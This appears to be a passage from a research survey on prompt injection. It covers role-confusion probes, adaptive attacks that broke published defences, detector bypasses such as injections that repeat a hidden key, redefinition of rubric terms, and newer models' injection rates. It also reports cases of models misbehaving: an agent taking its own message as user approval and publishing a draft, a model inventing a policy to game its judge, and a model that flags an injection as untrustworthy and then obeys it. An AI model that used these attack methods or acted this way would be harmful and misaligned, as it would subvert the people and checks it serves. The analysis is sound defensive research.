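charlescye agreed that the probes measure role confusion and don't control it, and based the causal claim on the 212 templates. The command stayed the same, and the researchers measured the user score before the model wrote anything, so obedience can't have caused the score. A hidden third factor would have to change with real tags, respond to claimed roles and affect compliance. In charlescye's view, anything that did all of this would be role identity or a component of it.

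This argument is reasonable but leaves some doubt. A message header also separates a command from the page around it, which might make the model more likely to notice the command and act on it, regardless of who seems to have sent it. Calling that separation a "component" of role identity makes the theory harder to refute but less specific. The evidence from forged reasoning is even harder to interpret, as charlescye concedes, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

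Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models. They measured how much injected text resembled system text and calculated the probability that an attack would score higher than a harmless document. On Qwen3.6-35B, this was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones, where 0.5 is chance. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were closer, at 0.80 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from its original task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma. Perceived role is associated with success in these models too, but it isn't the best predictor. The experiment wasn't a strict replication, because the original paper measured resemblance to user text and reasoning.

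### Knowing without acting

A competing explanation is that models' hidden states encode the presence of an injection, but the models fail to act on that information. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, to predict whether the latest tool output contained an injection. When tested on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from their training data, the probes ranked an injected output above a clean one with a probability between 0.93 and 0.98.

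The models often failed to use this information. In 47.0% of 634 turns where the probe correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B's input, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning never mentioned the risk.

Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. Whenever it detected an injection, the software began the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions. On a difficult set of fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. This gives some support to the view that training can solve the rest of the problem, because the missing step looks like a habit that a model could learn. However, the defence works only if the model accepts reasoning it didn't write, and forged-reasoning attacks rely on the same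 thing.

A probe could score highly at detecting injections without identifying who wrote them, though. It could pick up on suspicious wording, which would be closer to memorisation. Of the descriptions the researchers tried, the one that best matched Qwen3-8B's probe was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, which combines the source with the content. A false definition of "evidence" in a grant application contains no directive, so this signal might miss it.

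The two diagnoses may both be partly right. Role probes show that tags and style affect the same directions in a model's activations, but they can't rule out that the model stores the true tag somewhere else. Willison (2026) took the role confusion paper to confirm that models can't distinguish privileged text from untrusted text, but the probes can't establish that. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) treats the idea that models judge roles by style alone as a hypothesis, and describes a defence based on similar probes as highly effective. If that defence works by recovering the true role, the model must still store information about that role.

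The original probes also covered only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and relied on the assumption that each role corresponds to a direction in the activations, which fits some models better than others. Most of the detailed results come from gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues note that this model separates its roles unusually clearly and that many models don't separate reasoning in this way.

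There is also some evidence that models with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, recognise and react to text they have generated (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026). In one of the paper's tests, models were told that researchers might have written the start of their answer, and were advised to look for unnatural phrasing or a sudden change of style. A model that passes such a test may be judging by style, in which case a good enough forgery would fool it.

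### Shortcuts and the position of the framework

Training can teach a model to tell roles apart by features that merely tend to accompany them. To study this, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 attack-free examples, each with an instruction in the system message and an ambiguous text in the user message. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to label a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message might be a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The model had to label the question rather than answer it.

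The training raised the share of attacks that the model handled correctly from 10% to 90% on one set. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, wherever they appear.

Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this but left another shortcut, in which the model gave special weight to whatever came first. When the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction in the system message, performance on a simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Moving the instruction away from the start without adding meaningful words also lowered performance.

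Wang and colleagues expected further patches to reveal more shortcuts, so they tried to make the real boundary easier to detect. Models number their tokens by position, normally without gaps, but they skipped several hundred numbers between the last system token and the first user token. Like the embedding methods described earlier, this marks every token. With the original training data, Llama's success rate against attempts to extract a secret rose from 33% to 62%, but its success rate against attempts to take over the task rose only from 33% to 37%.

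Ye and colleagues found a similar position effect inside gpt-oss-20b. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The prompt's system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, its score fell quickly from one token to the next.

This suggests that later rules in a long framework may look less like system text to the model than earlier ones. The foundation could put its four steps at the top of the prompt and any background on its history below them. The order also helps the foundation in one respect, because applications always come after the steps.

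The model may still follow a rule despite a low system score. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the balance between the two scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an accuracy of 0.74 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone reached 0.59. Repeating a task at the end of a prompt also often helps, even though the repeated text is far from the start, so position can't be the only factor.

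### When a model takes its own words for the user's

A model can also mistake who wrote a message when there is no attacker. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found five typos, then wrote a message saying that the typos were intentional and that it should publish the draft. It published the draft, and when Dwyer asked about this, it insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

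In April 2026, Dwyer collected more cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. In one, the agent asked whether it should save its progress and then treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model for mislabelling the model's text. Readers then reported similar behaviour in other products, often in conversations close to the maximum length, which could mean the model is at fault.

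Ye and colleagues count such cases as role confusion, but the anecdotes can't show that. If the software had put the agent's words under a user tag, the model would have been right to read them as the user's. To rule this out, someone would have to inspect the exact string the model received. Either fault could be serious for the foundation. A reviewer might ask whether to waive step two, answer its own question and record that the programme officer had agreed. Letting only the officer's button trigger a waiver would prevent this, whether the model or the software was at fault.

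### What would settle the question

The most useful test of whether training can teach a model to tell who is speaking would use harmless instructions, because the model can't match them to known attacks. Researchers could put the same sentence, such as a request to discuss the budget first, in the foundation's prompt in some trials and in an application in others. A model that distinguishes roles should follow the sentence in the prompt and ignore it in the application, even when it imitates a style not covered in training. If large models passed at every position in a long prompt, and still acted on their own reasoning, training could probably solve most of the problem.

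Researchers could also train a new probe on text whose style conflicts with its tags. If the probe could identify the true tag in styles it had not been trained on, the model would have the information it needs and would only have to learn to use it. If no probe could do this, even after training designed to help, the case for outside enforcement would be much stronger.

Supporters of better wording could start from the finding that a plain statement can change the role a model perceives, since developers can make such statements too. They would have to show that, given the foundation's description of an application as an applicant's work, the model still treats it that way when the applicant presents it as something else. charlescye says telling a model to look for injections helps somewhat, but doesn't know whether it improves role perception or just makes the model detect suspicious text.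 Measuring the role scores with and without the foundation's description would help distinguish the two.

Redefinition needs its own test, because an applicant can redefine "evidence" without pretending to be anyone else. Researchers could select the reviews in which the probes correctly identify the definition as the applicant's text, and count how often the model still uses that definition. If it often does, the model is accepting definitions that applicants aren't entitled to make, even when it correctly attributes the text to them, and better role perception won't protect the rubric.

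## Do the defences survive an attacker who adapts?

Developers usually evaluate a defence with a static test, in which they run a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed. But a real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, revising it against the particular defence until it works or the budget runs out. For example, an applicant whose note has no effect can rewrite it and try again, and one who has read about the foundation's defence can write a note to get around it.

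### Why a fixed list says little

A static test measures an average, but security depends on the worst case. Let s(a, i) be 1 if attack a succeeds on target i and 0 if it fails. For a fixed list of attacks A, a static test reports

static rate = average of s(a, i) over all targets i and all attacks a in A

An adaptive test reports

adaptive rate = average over all targets i of max s(a, i), for a in T(i, b)

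where T(i, b) is the set of attacks the attacker tries on target i with a budget of b attempts. One success per target is enough, so a larger budget can only raise the rate. A defender can cut the static rate to zero by teaching a model to recognise everything on the list, and this may have no effect on the adaptive rate.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences. They think language models are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago, because developers reuse old lists of attacks or run general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

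StruQ and SecAlign delete their reserved delimiters from untrusted data. Jia and colleagues got around this with a small adaptation, making fake delimiters from ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way as the reserved ones. Combined with an automatic search for attack text, this raised the attack's score against SecAlign from 0.24 to 0.46 out of 1 on one benchmark and from 0.72 to 0.88 on another. The score against StruQ reached 1.00 on both.

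The same trick did not improve a handwritten attack on SecAlign, which scored 0.04 with it and 0.06 without it, perhaps because the fake delimiters doubled the attack's length. An adaptive attack can therefore fail because the attacker had a poor idea, so its failure doesn't show that the defence is secure.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, selects the best, and uses them to update the next round of proposals. The loop can take four forms.

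Gradient attacks, such as GCG, use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change. GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce about 20 tokens of attack text. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable for language models, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, and they used them against only one defence.

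In a reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is a language model. It sends a text to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and there are 32 sessions per target. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make successful approaches more likely.

A search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and does not update the attacker model's weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attempts, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The ratings matter because a record of only success or failure would show no progress until an attempt worked. Each search was limited to 800 queries.

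The fourth form relies on people. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which helped them decide what to change.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 90% of targets for most of the defences. An attack counted as successful on a target if any attempt worked.

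"The Attacker Moves Second" tested sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, and spotlighting, which marks that text, on agent tasks from AgentDojo. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models. One injection that beat sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't help here, because the agent still intends to do it. An applicant would be using the same method if their application told the reviewer to fill in an invented compliance form before starting step one of the review.

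Defences that train the model did no better. The reinforcement learning attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried, mostly with text that impersonated a system prompt. StruQ's software deletes forged delimiters, but the impersonation worked without them, which fits the evidence that models identify roles partly by style. Against Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate on agent tasks rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with search. Defences against jailbreaks failed too. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which automatically optimises a protective prompt, and attacks on Circuit Breakers, a training method, succeeded every time.

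The next group of defences adds a separate detector to flag injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack, which used the detector's confidence score, beat three of the four detectors at least 90% of the time. It beat the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notices, such as a company policy requiring the agent to delete a temporary file after changing a calendar entry. A detector strict enough to catch these would also flag many genuine notices.

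The table gives results from the search attack. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent finished. The median number of queries covers only the targets on which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
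|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

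On Gemini, the attacker needed about one extra query to get past spotlighting or sandwiching. PIGuard required more extra queries, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, whatever the defence, but the search succeeded on about half of the targets or more. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt defences add no robustness, which seems slightly too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. However, they ran each search only once, and results varied a great deal between runs. They expect a larger search budget to raise the rates on this model too.

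Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, because they followed each defence's original test and so used different tasks, models and attacks. The rows in the table are easier to compare because they share a benchmark and an attack. Even so, a low figure could mean either that a defence is strong or that the attack's search method was poorly suited to breaking it.

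### Defences that keep a secret

Two of the 12 defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the tool output. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool output rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection.

The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about how the defence worked, because some injections happened to take effect only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attack full details of the defence, the rate rose to 95%. The attack soon produced injections that told the agent to behave innocently if its task was to summarise.

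DataSentinel uses known-answer detection. Before the main model receives a document, a second model receives it after an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. If the second model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed an instruction in the document, so the software treats the document as contaminated. DataSentinel trains the second model to be unusually easy to hijack, so that even a weak injection would stop it from repeating the key.

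*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this idea fails because of its design. The attacker doesn't know the key, but the detector's prompt contains both the key and the injection. An injection can therefore tell the model to repeat the key if it has been asked for one, and otherwise to do the attacker's task. The detector repeats the key and passes the document, and the main model, which has not been asked for a key, does the attacker's task.

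The chance that the detector misses this injection is

P(missed) = ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector follows the defender's instruction and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected one. Both lead it to repeat the key. A detector that always follows one or the other will therefore always miss the injection. Training it to be easier to hijack lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂.

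Choudhary and colleagues wrote their attack by hand, without using the model's weights or an automatic search, and tested it with seven kinds of injected task. For six of them, DataSentinel caught fewer than 13% of the injections, and for one only about 1.5%. The attack succeeded up to 88% of the time. DataSentinel caught 53.5% of the injections when the task was to summarise a text. Its developers had used summarisation in training, so it may have learned to recognise that task in particular.

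Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel in a different way that is more relevant to the foundation. They asked a model to label the sentiment of a text, while the attacker tried to make it detect spam instead. The reinforcement learning attack found a passage that presented the change as a clarification of the labelling task, with sentiment as one signal of spam. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues observe that the passage redefined some terms without changing the form of the output, which could make it very hard to detect. The attacker found this method by searching for what worked, without being told to use redefinition.

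### People against search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, though hundreds of people may have tried it. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Success per attempt was much lower. In the sandwiching challenge with GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. About one submission in every 300 to 500 still took control of the agent, so the low rate does not show that the agent was nearly safe. Participants were not told which defences they faced, so they adapted to what they saw the agent do.

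### A filter that held

Ordinary code did much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. They put three invented credentials in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used the same model as the attacker trying to extract them, with safety filters off for both. The attacker sent ten messages per round and based the next round on those that had come closest to succeeding.

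A program scored each reply, giving 0.30 for each credential, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the prompt. In one early message, the attacker asked for a script to compare settings, and the reply scored 0.10. The attacker changed the request to a script for checking that the secrets had been properly removed. This gave a reason to include the real secrets, and the reply scored 0.95.

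Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. With no defence, the whole prompt leaked within 25 rounds. The table shows how long seven of the others lasted.

| Defence | Round of first score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against disclosure | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions stated in the prompt | 247 |
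| Sandwiching | 277 |
| Filter on the model's output | None in 500 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |

None of these defences had reached 0.9 after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look fairly good. Sandwiching had leaked nothing worse than a single phrase by then. The attacker got almost nothing for long periods, then broke through suddenly.

The output filter is a few lines of code that block any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that included it three more times each and found no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks across these runs, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

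This result is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the model had spelled a credential backwards or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded replies could get past both.

The ninth configuration also complicates the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke. It combined all the defences except the output filter, and its score never rose above 0.10 in 5,000 attacks. Leaking one credential in full would have scored 0.30, so several weak defences together prevented a full leak for at least that many attacks.

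A filter works for a credential because the defender knows in advance which text to block. The defender can't list the faulty sentences in a line of reasoning, because a sentence such as "The accounts support this claim" may be correct in one review and wrong in another, and a program can't tell which without checking the accounts. This particular filter would also block many good reviews, because reviewers often have to quote the rubric. The foundation could use a filter to keep a password or an officer's private address out of its reviews, but not to keep a false definition of "evidence" out of step two.

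### Web agents and harmless-looking pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for agents that use websites. The study put pop-ups on copies of ten real sites. Each pop-up carried an ordinary message, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a file. The address appeared only in the page's code, so a screenshot gave a defence little sign of the attack.

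An attacking model, told how each defence worked, could revise a pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds. The adapted pages got agents that saw only screenshots to complete the harmful action in 91.87% of runs, averaged over 10 defences. For agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links, the rate was 91.99%, averaged over 11 defences.

Most of this success came without adaptation. With no defence, the original pages succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs, and most of the defences hardly lowered these rates. Adaptation mattered mainly against the few defences that had some effect. Against SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in the screenshot, success rose from 24.3% to 78.3% for screenshot agents and from 15.9% to 80.6% for the others. Against DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, success rose from 60.9% to 88.3% for screenshot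 agents. When those agents were instead given worked examples of cautious reasoning, adaptation raised the rate from 36.9% to 69.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to zero. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot agents and 76.7% for the other agents. The success rates they report for the detector before retraining match those for the original pages, so the zero appears to come from a test in which the attacker did not adapt.

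### Defences built with an adaptive attacker in mind

Developers can train models against an attacker that adapts. Nasr and colleagues say that for image classifiers, this was the only kind of training against attacks that produced meaningful robustness, and it worked only against the kinds of attack used in training. Guo and colleagues train OpenAI's models this way, using an attacker that revises its messages as the target improves.

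In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most defences check whether a text looks like an injection, and that an attacker can change how it looks by rewording it. Their method, RETA, instead trains a model to reason about the user's task, which stays the same however the attacker words the injection. Before each action, the model should identify any text in the latest tool output that is meant to redirect it, and check that its next tool call follows from the user's request.

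RETA also rewards the attacking model for variety. Another model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the attacker gets a larger reward for a strategy that earlier ones don't already cover. In an earlier trial, He and colleagues had rewarded an attacker only for success, and it settled on two templates. The model trained against it learned to resist those templates, but its failure rate on an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

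The researchers first measured how much tests with fixed attacks overstate the strength of existing defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Adaptation may not explain the whole increase, because the two sets of test cases differed. The fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected because the undefended model was vulnerable to them.

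Six adaptive attacks against RETA succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B, and none reached 10%. Training on varied attacks and adding reasoning both seem to matter. The genetic search, the hardest of the six attacks for RETA, succeeded 50.0% of the time against a version trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the varied attacks without the reasoning, and 7.5% against the full method.

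With 40 cases, 7.5% is three successes, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 20%. The attacks were also fairly weak. Against undefended Qwen3-4B, the six attacks had an average success rate of 32.1%, and even the genetic search reached only 57.5%, although the cases were chosen because they were vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded every time against two of the three ordinary models they tested without a defence. This may be partly because a small model often fails to carry out the attacker's task even when it attempts it. Attacks on Meta SecAlign's method succeeded 12.5% of the time on average in He and colleagues' adaptive tests, but 96% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' tests, which used a much larger model. RETA might therefore also do worse against a stronger attacker or on a larger model.

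RETA had little effect on ordinary tasks, of which Qwen3-4B completed 60.8% with RETA and 61.9% without it. Under adaptive attack, the model with RETA completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign's method. It failed some of these tasks because it refused to use outside information that they required. In some successful attacks, the model wrote that the injected request was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The foundation couldn't assume that a reviewer had rejected a note just because the reviewer's reasoning said so.

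Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, proposed a defence called IntentGuard. It makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, at the start of its reasoning and again at the end. Ordinary software then looks for each listed instruction in the prompt, so the defence doesn't depend on the model's judgement of what is safe. If the software finds one in untrusted text, it either alerts the user or removes that text and runs the model again.

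Kang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for an attacker to adapt, because keeping an instruction off the list requires adding another instruction, which the model may list too. They tested the defence with PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly revises an attack, and let the attacker use the target's reasoning. On a set of web tasks, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.5% with Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% with gpt-oss-20b. The software raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks.

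The list sometimes omits instructions that the model carries out. When Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B under attack on AgentDojo, it carried out 10.9% of the instructions in the test without listing them. An attacker with a larger budget would try to make that happen more often. The developers of RETA and IntentGuard also ran their own adaptive tests, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong in tests by their developers.

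### Are such attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Cryptographers make similar assumptions, but they can rely on problems that would take more computing power to solve than anyone has. A small foundation could reasonably object that no applicant will train a language model to win a grant, but Nasr and colleagues don't think a defence should be called secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

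Their data are a better reply than the principle. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most ten rounds, and the attack on known-answer detection needed no search, so one person could do this much work in an afternoon.

The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. The search attack used the system's outputs and, for detectors, a confidence score, and the people in the competition could read the agent's reasoning. But a grant applicant sends one file and may wait three months for only a yes or no. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed between 390 and 2,770 messages to get past the defences that failed, and an operator could limit messages from one account or close the account long before that.

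But an applicant can also get feedback by building a similar reviewer and practising on it. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by taking pages adapted to one agent and using them unchanged on two others protected by the same defences. On average, the pages succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the agent and how it read the page. This suggests that an applicant who knew the foundation's defence wouldn't need access to its reviewer. An applicant who knew neither the defence nor the four steps would have to guess more, and these experiments don't show how much that would lower the success rate.

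The adaptive rates therefore probably overestimate the risk to a low-stakes system whose attackers get one attempt and no reply. The static rates are still a poor substitute, because they leave out attackers who practise. Developers could report the attack success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts and say what the attacker could see. The foundation could then choose the figure closest to its own situation, allowing for its many applicants, who can share a note that works.

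### Reasoning frameworks under adaptive attack

None of the adaptive studies above tested attacks meant to break a reasoning framework like the foundation's. They counted harmful tool calls, leaked credentials, clicks and forbidden outputs. IntentGuard comes closest because it imposes a reasoning procedure on the model, but Kang and colleagues measured whether attackers achieved their task, not whether the model still followed the procedure. Wei's tests of the Xinxue prompt were adaptive, but the attacks were jailbreaks, and Wei designed both the attacks and the defence.

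Liu, Yu and colleagues in effect ran an adaptive attack on a model judge by accident, when their model learned to invent a usage policy during reinforcement learning. The model proposed answers, the judge scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. This was only one training run, but it suggests that someone who optimises against a rubric can find false standards that other judges accept.

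Without a direct test, it is unsafe to assume that a framework resists adaptive attacks any better than sandwiching or a stated ranking of instructions, since all three are text that works only if the model follows it. The applicant also only needs to change a score, whereas most attackers in these studies want something harder, such as a strange tool call or a leaked password. Liu, Tang and Tung's false criteria beat most prompt warnings without any adaptation. A scoring model may also make the attacker's search easier, because an applicant practising at home can compare the marks it gives to different versions of the note. Nasr and colleagues had to add a second model to rate failed attempts.

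However, subtly changing the reasoning may be harder than raising the score. An attacker who wants a plausible review with all four steps in place has to satisfy two conditions at once and may need more attempts, though nobody has measured how many.

The evidence also has little bearing on frameworks that code enforces. Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or similar designs, because in most of their scenarios an agent built this way fixes its plan before it reads the injection, so the attack would fail. Five of the researchers had helped to build CaMeL. A program that runs the foundation's four steps has the same advantage, but in step two a model still has to judge whether a document supports a claim, and an applicant could run the adaptive loop against that judgment.

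## Are newer models closing the gap?

Most of the models that Nasr and colleagues attacked date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. Developers often report that their newest model is the hardest to inject. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Critics answer that the attack success rate on a developer's test can fall either because the model has improved or because the test has not kept up with attackers' methods.

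If newer models really do resist injection, the foundation could switch to a better one each year and put off paying for a program built around the model.

### What the developers report

Developers publish most of these figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The tests differ in what the agent has to do, how skilled the attacker is and how many attempts the attacker gets, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

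The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts. Digital Applied (2026) gives results for coding agents against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes a test without safeguards, the protections the company runs around the model. For OpenAI's models, the August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The October figures come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which covers OpenAI's published update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross gives robustness scores, so the table shows 100% minus each score.

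| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Coding agents, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 0.41% |
| Opus 5 system card, no safeguards, reasoning on | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| Opus 5 system card, no safeguards, reasoning off | Opus 4.8: 17.8% | Opus 5: 4.30% |
| OpenAI, direct injection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% | GPT-6 Sol: 0.01% |
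| OpenAI, indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Sol: 2.87% |

The newer model did better in every row. The OpenAI rows are the least certain, because the attacks may have changed between August and October. In August, the direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which an attacker improves by competing against a defender. Self-play should produce stronger attacks than a fixed list does, but the attacks become a fixed list if a developer saves them and reuses them on its next model.

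There are newer models than these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

Progress on one test doesn't guarantee progress on another. Attacks on coding agents succeeded four-fifths less often against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, than against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But in the test without safeguards in Opus 5's system card, attacks on Mythos 5 with reasoning succeeded 29.7% of the time, hardly better than the 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had the lowest rate in that test at 0.93%, so general ability isn't what makes a Claude model resistant there.

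The best headline figure is for browser agents, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. The scenarios aren't a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, since a real attacker looks for whatever the developer left out. Even if they were, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20 (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about its alignment tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

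### How much comes from safeguards

An attack success rate can also fall because the developer improved the software around the model. Anthropic separated this effect from improvements in the model itself in an earlier test of browser agents, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Each rate is the share of all attacks on a model that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
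|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4. Opus 4.5 was more resistant than both, but the improved safeguards made a bigger difference, cutting every model's attack success rate by at least 80%. The original safeguards had done little for Opus 4.5.

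A developer who builds on the bare model may not get these safeguards. The "model alone" column is therefore the better guide for the foundation, unless its supplier confirms that the safeguards cover its reviewer. For the same reason, the 3.70% for Opus 5 without safeguards may be more useful to the foundation than the zero for browser agents.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

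P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, as mentioned earlier. At GPT-6 Sol's indirect injection rate of 2.87%, the chance is about 25% after 10 attempts and 95% after 100. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, it is 98% after 100. The newer model would stop about a quarter of the individual attempts that succeed against the older one, but would barely lower an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts. To keep that chance at 1%, p has to be about 0.01%, which is the rate OpenAI now reports for direct injection.

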